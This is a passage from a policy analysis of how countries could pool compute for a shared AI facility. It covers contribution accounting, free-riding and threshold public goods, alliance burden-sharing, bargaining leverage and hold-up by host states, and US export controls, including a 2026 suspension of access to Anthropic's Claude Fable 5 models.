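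A single number probably can't measure every contribution, because the ranking of machines depends on the job, and chips with poor links may still be fine for testing a finished model. The partners could instead agree on a few standard jobs, such as one large training run, one fine-tuning job and one batch of tests, and credit each contribution for the kind of job it will do. They would have to rerun these jobs as chips age. The American ACCESS programme already converts credits between different kinds of research computers at exchange rates based on benchmarks, according to Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Compute*. IN2P3 reports that physicists are also developing a GPU benchmark with eight real workloads, but a chip that is good at reconstructing particle tracks may be less good at training a language model.

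The 2004 draft also suggests reporting each contribution at what it would have cost CERN to provide the same thing. A facility could borrow this method to compare GPU-hours with engineers or storage, and to correct the stated value of contributions that companies report at list price.

The partners would still have to decide whether to credit hours promised, made available or used. Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed staff at seven British organisations and found that computing centres normally record the time a job reserves, even if the processors sit idle for much of it. That is a real problem for judging users, but the draft seems right to value a partner's contribution by what was available afterwards. A state that promised 1,000 working GPUs and made them available has kept its promise even if the laboratory can't keep them all busy, while a state that connected only 600 of them has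 not.

### Why partners comply, and whether AI would be different

Published accounts can embarrass agencies that contribute too little, since their representatives sit on the same review board and a partner that pledges nothing is easy to spot. However, the grid kept running in 2018 even though ATLAS could not get reliable figures from its main centres. Accurate accounts are therefore unlikely to be the main reason partners deliver, though a rough idea of who is contributing may be enough to shame a partner that falls far short.

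Benefits to a partner's own scientists seem more important. An agency that withholds computing slows an experiment on which its own physicists have spent years, and they will lobby for the money. Chakaberia's group, for example, planned to push harder for a hardware budget. The grid has not needed to add a formal penalty. Opinion was divided at a 2024 workshop session, WLCG's *Introduction to [FIN] strategy* (2024), on whether to monitor pledges against each partner's share of authors.

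The sums are also small. The American plan for ALICE included $170,000 for processors at Berkeley in 2026. An equal one-seventh share of EFAI's planned hours would be worth about €33 million a year, assuming new chips at €2.30 an hour. A research agency can find $170,000 by postponing another purchase, but it would probably need ministers to approve €33 million a year, and they would ask what the country was getting in return.

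WLCG has no comparable group of partners that lacks published accounts or scientists in the experiments, so its record cannot show which of these explanations matter. But some of them would not apply to AI. The sums would plainly not be small for a facility that trains large models, and the surplus would probably disappear. Much of the processing that the American group gives ALICE comes from old, out-of-warranty machines that few others would pay to use. Recent GPUs have plenty of paying users, so a state that lends spare ones gives up rental income or denies them to its own companies.

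A partner's scientists could still have an interest in a civilian laboratory if researchers from each contributing country work on its projects. That interest would weaken if the commercial benefits went mainly to one country's firms. Poland's finance ministry, for example, may not care much about a faster experiment if the resulting company is in Munich.

Published accounts would work for civilian computing if the partners metered it properly. A defence ministry might refuse to publish how many chips it has, where they are and when they are busy. The partners could let a small inspection team see the figures in confidence, but a government that fell short would then face no public embarrassment. Political conflict can disrupt even open science. In February 2026, WLCG was waiting to hear from CERN's legal service about the pledges and network link of JINR, a research institute in Dubna, Russia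 (WLCG, 2026). With military AI, partners would have more reason to exclude a country they had stopped trusting, even if it had delivered every hour it promised.

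## When does a partner gain by contributing too little?

Physics agencies have mostly delivered the processing they pledged to CERN's computing grid, even though nobody fines them for falling short. Partners in an AI facility may be less reliable, because one can sometimes get nearly the same benefit by letting the others pay. That gain depends mainly on who can use the results and whether the facility still works without the partner's share.

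### Five partners and a shared benefit

Five partners can each buy one unit of compute for a facility. A unit costs 100, and the research it makes possible is worth 30 to every partner, including those that bought nothing. Each unit therefore brings the group 150 at a cost of 100. If all five partners buy, each gets 150 from the five units, pays 100 and ends up 50 ahead.

However, a partner that decides alone compares the cost with its own benefit. It pays 100 for a unit and gets back 30, so buying leaves it 70 worse off whatever the others do. If the other four buy and it doesn't, it gets 120 instead of the 50 it would have made by buying. All five can reason this way, so nobody buys, and each gets zero instead of 50.

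Suppose instead that a unit produces no shared research, only computing time worth 150 to the partner that bought it. A partner then gains 50 by paying and nothing by not paying, so it has no motive to underpay. EuroHPC's national shares come close to this arrangement.

Most facilities would produce a mixture of shared and private benefits. Suppose a unit costs 100 and produces research worth 30 to each partner. If it also gives its buyer computing time worth 80, the buyer gets 110 and is willing to pay. If the time is worth only 60, the buyer gets 90 and refuses, although the group as a whole would have gained 110 after paying for the unit. The partners therefore only have to make sure that each buyer gets more than 70 in private benefits that it would miss if it didn't buy the unit. A laboratory like EFAI, which may choose projects regardless of which state supplied the computing time,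 would give a contributing state little private benefit.

### When the facility needs every partner

Some facilities are of little use until they reach a certain size. If a training run needs 10,000 chips with a certain amount of memory and the partners supply 8,000, they may not be able to train the model at all. Economists call this a threshold public good. In a threshold version of the example, the facility works only if it has all five units, and it then gives each partner 150. The table shows a partner's net gain or loss in the original version and in this one.

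| How many of the others buy | Shared benefit: it buys | Shared benefit: it doesn't | Five units needed: it buys | Five units needed: it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| 1 | −40 | 30 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | −10 | 60 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 90 | −100 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 120 | 50 | 0 |

With the shared benefit, a partner does better in every row by not buying. When the facility needs five units, a partner does better by buying if the other four buy, and worse by buying if any of them doesn't. It is then stable for everybody to buy or for nobody to buy, meaning that no partner can do better by changing only its own choice. The problem is now one of assurance, because each partner is willing to pay but wants to know that the others will.

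A refund removes most of the risk. If the partners pay into an account that returns the money unless all five have paid, every loss of 100 in the table becomes zero, and no partner can do worse by paying than by withholding.

A facility that needs every partner's contribution is fragile. If each of five partners independently has a 90% chance of getting the money through its parliament, all five succeed only 59% of the time. A facility designed to run on four units would get enough money 92% of the time. But the spare unit restores the incentive to free-ride, since a partner that expects the other four to pay can get its 150 without contributing.

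Bargaining over shares has a similar effect. Suppose the partners need 500 in total but each can offer any amount. If four of them offer 125 each, the fifth can offer nothing. The four still come out 25 ahead, so they would rather pay than lose the facility. An equal split is fairer but no more stable. Every partner therefore has a reason to hold out for a smaller share, and if several do so at once, the facility fails even though every partner wanted it.

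### What groups do in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that this failure is common. Alberti and Cartwright (2010), in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*, put 120 University of Kent students in fixed groups of five for 25 rounds. In the basic version, each student received 55 tokens a round and decided, without talking to the others, how many to give to a group account. If the group gave at least 125, every member received 50 extra tokens, including anyone who had given nothing. If it gave less, everyone got their tokens back.

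If everyone in a group had contributed an equal share of 25 tokens, each member would have ended up 25 tokens better off. The students risked nothing by giving. Yet the groups reached the target in only half of the rounds, and their success rate fell from 60% in the first five rounds to 35% in the last five.

Alberti and Cartwright also varied the number of tokens and the target. Groups succeeded in 65% and 71% of rounds in the two versions where members had to give almost everything they had, and in 60% and 70% where they had far more than they needed. Alberti and Cartwright suggest that coordination is hardest in between, where a member can leave the work to others and saves a lot by doing so. The evidence for this is thin because each version had only four or five groups. In the published version, *Does the endowment of contributors make a difference in threshold public-good games?*, they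 call the evidence on success rates "more mixed".

The size of the project's payoff has a clearer effect. In *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, Croson and Marks (2000) found that people contribute more when the project has a high step return, which is its total value to the group divided by the threshold cost. In Alberti and Cartwright's list of earlier experiments, Croson and Marks's groups succeeded 33% of the time at a step return of 1.2, 59% at 2 and 63% at 3. The five-partner facility is worth 750 and costs 500, so its step return is 1.5. The most similar treatment on the list, with groups of five and a step return of 1.56, succeeded only 30% of the time, though its players had to give up 80% of their tokens.

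Alberti and Cartwright (2016), in *Full Agreement and the Provision of Threshold Public Goods*, report that advising everyone to pay an equal share did not raise groups' success in funding a shared good above 60% in an earlier experiment. They tested a rule under which each member wrote down what every member should pay, and the group got the good only if all the lists matched and the total reached the target. Despite this stricter requirement, groups succeeded more often once they had some experience with it. A member who tries to pay less than the others expect blocks the deal for everyone, including himself, so members can agree to pay without worrying that someone will take advantage of them.

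A treaty could work much the same way if it listed every partner's contribution and took effect only after all of them had ratified it. Alberti and Cartwright make the comparison with EU budget decisions, which need unanimity. But each partner would then have a veto, which it could use to demand better terms.

Money the partners have already spent can't be refunded, and another family of experiments covers that case. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original design. Six players received €40 each and had ten rounds to collect €120 for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, each paying €0, €2 or €4 a round. If they missed the target, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version.

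When failure carried a 90% risk of losing the money players had left, a player who had paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20 if the group succeeded and an average of €2 if it failed. Even so, only about half of the groups succeeded. Most of the groups that failed in the experiment missed by a small margin, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, so their members had paid nearly the whole cost and still risked losing the rest of their money.

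Talking seems to help. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about their prospects, but genuine free-riders did not change their behavior.

The students in these experiments took home about £10, and their behaviour is a poor guide to how finance ministries will act. Governments negotiate for months, know who they are dealing with and can sign contracts, so the 50% success rate is not a forecast for a compute facility. But the experiments give a reason to doubt that partners will pay just because the project is profitable for all of them and they can have their money back if it fails.

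### Large partners and small ones

The five partners have been identical so far, but real partners differ in size, as Germany and Luxembourg do. If one partner is four times the size of each of the others, a unit of shared research is worth 120 to it and still 30 to each of them. The large partner will now buy a unit even if nobody else does, because the unit costs only 100. It then bears the entire cost and receives half of the benefit, while the small partners get 30 each and pay nothing.

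The facility will also be too small. Extra units usually add less than earlier ones, so suppose the next unit is worth half as much, or 60 to the large partner and 15 to each small one. The group would gain 120 for a cost of 100, but no single partner would gain enough to buy it alone.

Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser worked out this logic for military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). In their model, each ally keeps spending until one more unit of defence is worth no more to that ally than it costs. The group would do best if spending continued until one more unit was worth no more to all the allies together than it cost. In the simplest version of the model, a small ally spends nothing once the large one has bought as much defence as it wants for itself. In a more realistic version, the small ally uses part of what it saves to buy extra defence, so it pays something,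 but less than its size would suggest.

They tested this on 14 NATO members. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, the United Kingdom 7.0%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between a country's size and the percentage it spent was 0.49 (1 would mean identical rankings), which is statistically significant at the 5% level.

But the result depends heavily on a few countries. Portugal was the second-smallest economy and spent 7.7%, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO. The correlation would be 0.73 without Portugal and 0.36 without the United States, and 0.36 is too low to be statistically significant for 13 countries.

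Olson and Zeckhauser found similar patterns elsewhere. Among 97 members of the United Nations in 1961, larger countries tended to pay a higher proportion of their assessed contributions (a correlation of 0.40). Larger donors also gave a higher percentage of their income as foreign aid in 1960, but the correlation for 1962 was weaker and not statistically significant.

NATO's shared infrastructure makes a more interesting test. The allies paid for their own armies but split the cost of common depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages. Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960 give these shares of the total for the 14 countries:

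| Country | National income | Military spending | Infrastructure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 8.8% | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Denmark | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

For infrastructure, the smaller countries paid more relative to their income, with a correlation with size of −0.54. The five-partner example shows why a fixed percentage might have this effect. If each partner pays a fifth of every unit, a unit costs it 20 and brings it 30, so all five will vote to buy, each knowing that its 20 brings in another 80 from the others. EU matching of national payments works similarly, although the EU takes half of the machine's time in return.

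Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that the cost-sharing rule was not the only difference. The depots and pipelines were all in continental Europe, brought foreign money into the host countries and eventually became their property. The sums were also small enough for a minor ally to gain some prestige cheaply. The country that hosts a compute facility would get similar private benefits, so paying a large share wouldn't by itself prove that the sharing rule was working.

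In the economic model of alliances, disagreement among partners can increase contributions. An ally that distrusts its neighbours or has ambitions of its own keeps larger forces than it would for the alliance alone, and the other allies benefit from them. Economists have since extended the model to spending that produces both shared and private benefits, which probably describes most compute contributions better. A government that builds a cluster mainly to support its own firms may contribute more than one that cares only about the common project.

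Fear, like ambition, can keep a partner contributing when it could rely on others. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew, although it could have cut back. A partner that is badly frightened by a rival's military AI might also keep contributing, but one that wants a better chatbot for its civil service probably wouldn't.

Laboratory results are mixed. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a collective-risk experiment, reports that poor players contributed a disproportionate amount. Players had to reach a fixed target or risk losing what they had left. Olson and Zeckhauser's model has no target, so a small ally can always contribute a little less without bringing down the alliance. Small partners may therefore free-ride less when the facility has a minimum size and they believe it won't reach that size without them.

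### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

In the original example, the benefit depends on the total number of units, no matter who buys them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, points out that many public goods work differently and describes two other cases. In a weakest-link case, the result depends on the smallest contribution, as with a chain. In a best-shot case, it depends on the largest, as when several people try for a single prize that would benefit the whole community. He showed that the shortfall tends to be milder in weakest-link cases than when the total matters, and worse in best-shot cases. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this in experiments where players moved one after another.

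The value of pooled compute depends mostly on the total contributed. If five states promise equal hours for many separate experiments and one delivers only half its share, the laboratory loses a tenth of its hours. The others can make up the difference, which helps the laboratory but also benefits the state that underdelivered. A single large training run, however, needs a minimum number of chips. If the partners spread the run over several sites that must wait for each other, its speed also depends on the slowest site, so a partner that installs a faster machine than the rest may not speed it up at all.

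Research findings are closer to a best-shot good, because a second team that found the same thing would add nothing. Suppose one team, at a cost of 100, can find a cheaper way to train models, and the finding is worth 150 to each of the five partners. A partner would pay for the team if it were sure nobody else would, since it would still be 50 ahead. But it would gain the full 150 if another partner paid, so it would rather wait.

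The partners can solve this by choosing one team and paying 20 each. But research rarely has a certain outcome. If each team has a 50% chance of success, adding a second raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 75%, so some duplication is worthwhile. Published safety tests are somewhat similar, because one good test can serve everyone who uses the model.

Protecting model weights is a weakest-link problem when every partner holds a copy, because a thief needs only one. Suppose four partners each have a 5% chance of losing their copy in a given year and a careless fifth partner has a 50% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out is 59%. A careful partner that cut its own risk from 5% to 1% would lower that figure only to 58%, so it has little reason to spend more. If the careless partner instead cut its risk to 5%, the figure would fall to 23%.

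The careless partner has a good reason to improve, since its effort determines how secure the weights are and it also loses if they leak. This fits Hirshleifer's finding that free-riding is less of a problem when the result depends on the weakest contributor. But his reasoning assumes that the partner cares enough about the result. A country that joined for the research and has no rival to fear may value secrecy much less than its partners do. Those partners could pay for its security, or keep the weights at one or two well-guarded sites and let everyone use the model remotely. Remote access would leave fewer copies to protect but would make the partners without copies dependent on the hosts.

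### Who gets to use the model

Partners can easily reserve GPU-hours for those who paid. Once a model is finished, they have to decide whether to publish the weights, keep them for members or sell access. The five-partner example can illustrate the effect of each choice if we assume that the research output is a model and that each unit of compute still adds 30 to its value for each user.

A country that pays 100 gets a model worth 150, whether or not the partners publish the weights. If they publish them, as in the original case, a country that stays out gets the four-unit model, worth 120, for free, which leaves it 70 better off than if it had paid. Under a members-only rule, it gets nothing by staying out and is 50 worse off than if it had paid.

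The rule works only once the group is large enough. Three members would each pay 100 for a model worth 90, but with four members the model would be worth 120. No country wants to be among the first three unless it knows a fourth will join. The partners therefore face the assurance problem again, although they now need only four members instead of all five.

The members-only rule also harms the countries it excludes. If ten more countries would each get 150 from the same five-unit model, the rule deprives them of 1,500 in total. The five partners' own gain is only 250. Sharing a copy of the weights costs next to nothing, so most of this loss is waste. The loss is worth accepting if the partners would otherwise build nothing, because then the ten countries would have no model either. But if enough partners would have paid anyway, perhaps because they wanted the computing time, exclusion does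 a lot of harm for little benefit.

The partners could limit the harm by giving access to countries that could never have afforded to join, since they would lose no contributions by doing so. They would have to offer this access remotely, because a country that held the model weights could pass them on to others that could have paid.

A paid licence falls between these options, and its effect depends on the price. At 60, a partner could leave, license the four-unit model worth 120 and gain 60, compared with 50 if it stays. The partners would have to charge more than 70 to make staying the better choice, before counting any licence income they share. But at a price of 80, a country that values the model at 75 goes without it, even though a copy would cost the partners almost nothing. With enough paying customers, licence income also makes membership more attractive, but the partners can't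 rely on it until they have a model that others want to buy.

Delayed release involves a similar calculation. If the partners publish the weights after a year and the model has by then lost half its value, a country that waited gets 60 without contributing, which is still more than the 50 it would gain by contributing. In this example, contributing is the better choice only if the delay is long enough for the model to lose more than about 58% of its value. The delay can be shorter in a fast-moving field, because models lose their value sooner.

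Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that free-riding is especially severe with open models because anyone can use them for free, but somebody must pay to produce and maintain them. The heaviest users tend to be rich organisations that contribute least. One response is a share-alike licence, which lets people use a model if they share what they build from it on the same terms. Users then contribute work instead of money, and nobody is excluded at the start. Garrido-Merchán counts the licence of BLOOM, a language model that a large research collaboration trained on a public supercomputer, as an attempt of this kind, but considers enforcement an open problem.

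Members-only access also has an enforcement problem. Shutting out a partner that defaults after the model exists saves the others nothing, because its use of the weights doesn't limit theirs. They may also want to keep it as an ally or a customer. Olson and Zeckhauser similarly argued that military alliances usually lose by expelling a member, so the threat of expulsion isn't very credible. If the partners share computing time instead, they are more likely to carry out the threat because they get the defaulter's hours.

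Garrido-Merchán also observes that exclusion is the only sanction most shared AI projects have, and that it is too blunt to keep partners cooperating. A partner that pays 80 of the 100 it owes because of a budget crisis is still useful to the others, and they would lose the 80 by expelling it. They could instead give that partner the new model a few months late, or fewer compute hours, until it has paid the rest.

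## What gives one partner leverage over the others?

Partners hesitate to expel a member they need, even one that pays late. This dependence also affects the first negotiation. The partner with the best outside option would lose least if the talks failed, so it can hold out for the most.

### Splitting a joint gain

Suppose a joint facility is worth 900 to partners A and B together. Alone, A could get 300 and B could get 100, for a total of 400. Cooperation therefore adds a surplus of 500, and they have to agree on how to divide it.

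In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximizes the product of the two partners' gains. If A receives *x*, it gains *x* − 300. B receives 900 − *x*, so it gains 800 − *x*. The product (*x* − 300)(800 − *x*) is largest when the two gains are equal, at 250 each, so A receives 550 and B receives 350.

If B builds a computer that raises its outside option to 300, the surplus shrinks to 300 and each partner receives 450. B gains 100, although it never leaves and the facility produces no more than before. B would therefore be willing to spend up to 100 on an alternative it never uses, which is a waste for the group. B would gain the same 100 if its own option stayed at 100 and A's fell to 100.

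The calculation assumes that both partners know these numbers. In practice, B knows its own alternative better than A does and has a reason to exaggerate it. If B insists that it could get 700 alone, A will conclude that they have nothing to gain from a deal, and the talks may collapse even though both would have profited.

Nash's solution also assumes that the partners can divide the 900 however they like. They can divide GPU-hours or money that way, but only one country can host a single campus, and governments care about hosting, as the dispute over the site of the ITER fusion reactor showed. The solution assumes equal bargaining strength too. If A can wait but B's budget expires in December, A might get 60% of the surplus, which would leave A with 600 and B with 300.

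Some economists would dispute the result even if all this held. When they model bargaining as a series of offers between equally patient partners, a partner's outside option matters only if that partner would prefer it to the deal. An equal split of the whole 900 gives each partner 450, more than the 300 or 100 available from leaving, so neither threat to leave is believable and the split stays equal.

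Which version fits depends on what the partners already have during the talks, and a working machine probably gives a partner much more leverage than a good plan to build one. If B already runs a national machine, it benefits from it every month without a deal and can hold out for better terms, as in Nash's version. If B would start building only after the talks broke down, A can ignore the plan unless it is better for B than the deal.

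### What partners can bargain with

A partner's money gives it leverage mainly before it has paid, and only if nobody else would pay instead. A rich partner can set conditions if nobody could replace its share. If ten countries each offer €100 million, any one of them has much less leverage, because the other nine could cover its share for about €11 million each.

A site is harder to replace if it already has electricity available. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. For an American site, a year's delay cost about $540 million over the centre's life, more than 5% of its value, while doubling the price of electricity cost $441 million. A host that could start a year before anyone else could therefore charge a lot for power before its partners would do better elsewhere.

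By the same estimates, a project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States. Germany is the slowest of the ten. But a host's leverage depends on its lead over the next-best site, and that lead can disappear quickly. India, for example, would rise from fifth to second in the ranking if its projects took a year less. The model also assumes that the owner sells computing at market prices, so a public laboratory might lose less by waiting.

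The Netherlands has a rarer asset in ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. However, the Dutch government would find it hard to use ASML as leverage within a compute facility, because the partners buy finished chips. Stopping ASML's exports would first hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, and would affect the facility only later. The threat would give the Netherlands more leverage over the United States, whose chip designers depend on those chipmakers' factories.

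Researchers are also scarce. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That total includes people who have emigrated, and a government can't pledge researchers who are free to take jobs elsewhere. A good team willing to move together may have real leverage, but that leverage belongs more to the team than to the country.

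A veto can give a partner more leverage than its contribution justifies. Suppose five partners share a surplus of 500, of which one small state's contribution accounts for only 20. If the others can go ahead without that state, they won't give it more than 20. If the treaty needs every signature, the whole 500 depends on that state, and the Nash bargaining solution splits the surplus equally, giving it 100. Weighting votes by financial contribution, as EuroHPC does, weakens this leverage.

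The last source of leverage is the threat to leave, which again depends on a partner's alternatives. In the original example, B receives 350 and would get only 100 by leaving, so A can safely ignore the threat. An outsider could change that with a better offer. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on what it would take for middle powers to build frontier AI without the United States, Leicht (2026) expects the American government to try this. It might, for instance, offer Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls.

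If the outsider offers B 400, A can match it. A would give B up to 600 rather than fall back on its own 300, so only an offer above 600 breaks up the partnership. But even an unsuccessful offer forces A to give B a larger share to stay. As a remedy, Leicht proposes that the members commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance.

### When the host raises its price

A partner can lose its leverage once it has paid. Suppose partner B gives 300 towards machines in partner A's country and is promised computing time worth 450. When the machines are running, A demands more money for electricity and guards. B can't get its 300 back, and if it refuses, it gets nothing. A would keep the extra capacity, but that is worth only 150 to A without B's engineers and data.

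The two are now bargaining over 450. If they fail to agree, A gets 150 and B gets nothing. Splitting the remaining 300 equally gives A 300 in total and B 150, so B has paid 300 for something worth 150. Economists call this hold-up. If B expects it, B won't invest, even though the original terms would have left it 150 ahead, and A loses a partner because it can't convincingly promise to keep to those terms.

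A host may do this in good faith, because a new government decides that the old one gave away too much or because residents object to the facility's use of the grid. Partners can also put pressure on the host. If it has built a power connection and a hall that nobody else wants, they can threaten to put the next machine somewhere else unless it cuts its charges.

One remedy is to use several sites. If B also hosts machines that A needs, A knows that B can retaliate. But training is slower whenever one run has to span both sites.

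The partners can also write immunities into a treaty. CERN's agreement with Switzerland bars Swiss officials from entering its premises without its consent. A treaty for an AI facility could go further by protecting the machines from seizure, guaranteeing electricity on the same terms as other large users get, and letting partners remove their hardware and data. A host that wanted more money would then have to break a treaty in public. But the treaty couldn't stop the host from cutting off the electricity, and the chips might be obsolete before arbitration ended.

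An exit payment makes shutting a partner out less attractive to the host. If A must refund B's 300 when it shuts B out, A's alternative falls from 150 to −150 and B's rises from zero to 300. Under the same calculation, B then gets its full 450 and A gets nothing extra. The refund should shrink as the chips age, because B will have used part of what it paid for. B must also be able to collect the refund, since a host that ignores the access terms may also refuse to pay. A deposit in a third country would help.

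The short life of AI chips also gives partners some protection. If they replace the machines about every four years, a host that uses its control to extract concessions may get no funding for the next generation. The danger is greatest when the host doesn't expect another generation anyway. Partners could also take home a copy of the weights after each training run, which would leave the host with leverage only over future work, but every extra copy adds to the risk of theft.

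### American chips and American customers

Outsiders can have leverage over all the partners at once, and the United States has the most because its companies design most of the processors. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the US chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for its planned gigafactories, according to The Brussels Times. The letters followed an EU–US trade deal. Letters of intent usually aren't binding, and a chip company can't promise that its government will let it ship.

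The US government can also restrict who uses the chips after they are delivered. In November 2026 it issued a rule to stop restricted users from getting round controls by renting advanced chips in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Data centres must check whether people in countries under US arms embargoes own or control their customers, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A facility with a site in Singapore would therefore need US permission for its advanced chips there, whatever its members had agreed.

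Large customers are another source of outside leverage. The EU and member states will support gigafactories by promising to buy computing time. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU will buy time worth at most 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match this. If both buy 17%, the operator has to find other customers to cover about two-thirds of the cost. The tender lets large foreign cloud companies fill the gap, and their services may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. Bidders must show how they would reduce their dependence on a few big customers over time. Until that dependence fell, an American company that rented half the machines could bargain hard whenever its contract came up for renewal.

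### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known software flaws.

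Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a law firm's analysis, Commerce cited two legal authorities. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American technology from military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

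The regulation is a poor legal basis for the letter, because it concerns particular countries and the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who asks Fable a question never sees its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival with enough of the answers can train its own model on them, but the essay expresses doubt that this makes access an export.

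Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority for the order plausible but notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access. The bill suggests that existing law did not clearly grant that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But the legal doubts did little to help allies, because Anthropic had shut the models off within hours, faster than most courts could rule.

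The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Commerce Secretary kept the option of reimposing the controls. The government has since created a wider framework for new models but had not published it as of October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

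It is hard to say how much the suspension harmed allies, because most of the evidence is statements by politicians. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access to Fable (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

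Governments also tried to get closer to the American companies. The G7 discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to the Grenada Chronicle. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that at the start of July the European Commission was seeking access to Mythos, and the EU had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain alliance.

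In the Nash example, the suspension lowers the outside options of partners that rely on American models. If A's and B's outside options each fall by 100, the partners still receive 550 and 350, but both have more reason to agree because they would together lose 700 instead of 500 if they failed to. If only A relies on American models, its outside option falls to 200 and the split becomes 500 to 400, as leverage shifts towards the partner that depends less on those models.

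The facility would be less exposed to a sudden US government order than a subscription is. The US can block new chips, but those already in Finland or France would keep working, at least until they needed spare parts. The US would still have strong leverage over the partners every few years, when they had to buy replacements.

### Would partners do better outside?

The simplest alternative is to rent access from several suppliers. This protects a country against one company's failures and price rises, but does little against the US government if all the suppliers are American. Two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). Renting still makes sense for work that could move to an older model for a few weeks, which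 probably includes most office work.

A country that runs open-weight models on its own hardware avoids this danger, but Abecassis and colleagues estimate that these models lag closed ones by three to six months or more. If a model loses half its value in a year, a three-month lag makes an open model worth about 16% less than the latest closed one, and a six-month lag makes it worth 29% less. A country that would get 300 from the latest closed model could then get roughly 210 to 250 from an open one. Both figures are rough, and the lag estimates predate Fable 5.

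In Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, the investor Anirudh Suri suggests that a bloc of middle powers could threaten to switch to open models if the United States tightened access to its models. The threat would worry companies that sell closed models, but it would worry Nvidia much less because the bloc would probably run open models on American chips.

A country could also host American data centres in exchange for access to frontier models. In an 80,000 Hours interview that traeai reproduces, Leicht recommends building them for companies short of capacity and asking for guaranteed access on terms at least as good as American customers get. The host would have some protection, because it could interrupt the company's business if the company broke its word. But a promise from the company doesn't bind the Commerce Department, which gave the order in June. The host also needs something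 scarce to offer, such as a site that could be running a year earlier than others. Leicht thinks the Emirates, which had to work hard to get their deals at all, could not ask for much in return.

Leicht prefers such deals, but in *The Moonshot* he accepts that countries would need their own frontier AI if the best models proved decisive and the United States remained unreliable, and he thinks the evidence increasingly points that way. He objects to doing it cheaply. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to the essay, guywj puts the cost of his version at $500 billion, more than ten times what the Centre for Future Generations budgets for its facility's first three years. Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be the most likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees.

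The Carnegie researchers mostly want middle powers to work with the United States. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, with faster approval for each other's data centres and joint safety research. By their comparison, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic cluster in Indiana, which is discouraging for a rival project.

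Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that if the partners coordinated their existing and planned computing, it would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, but they concede that keeping up would probably take much more investment. This concession weakens their case considerably, because a country that wanted lasting independence would have to keep up.

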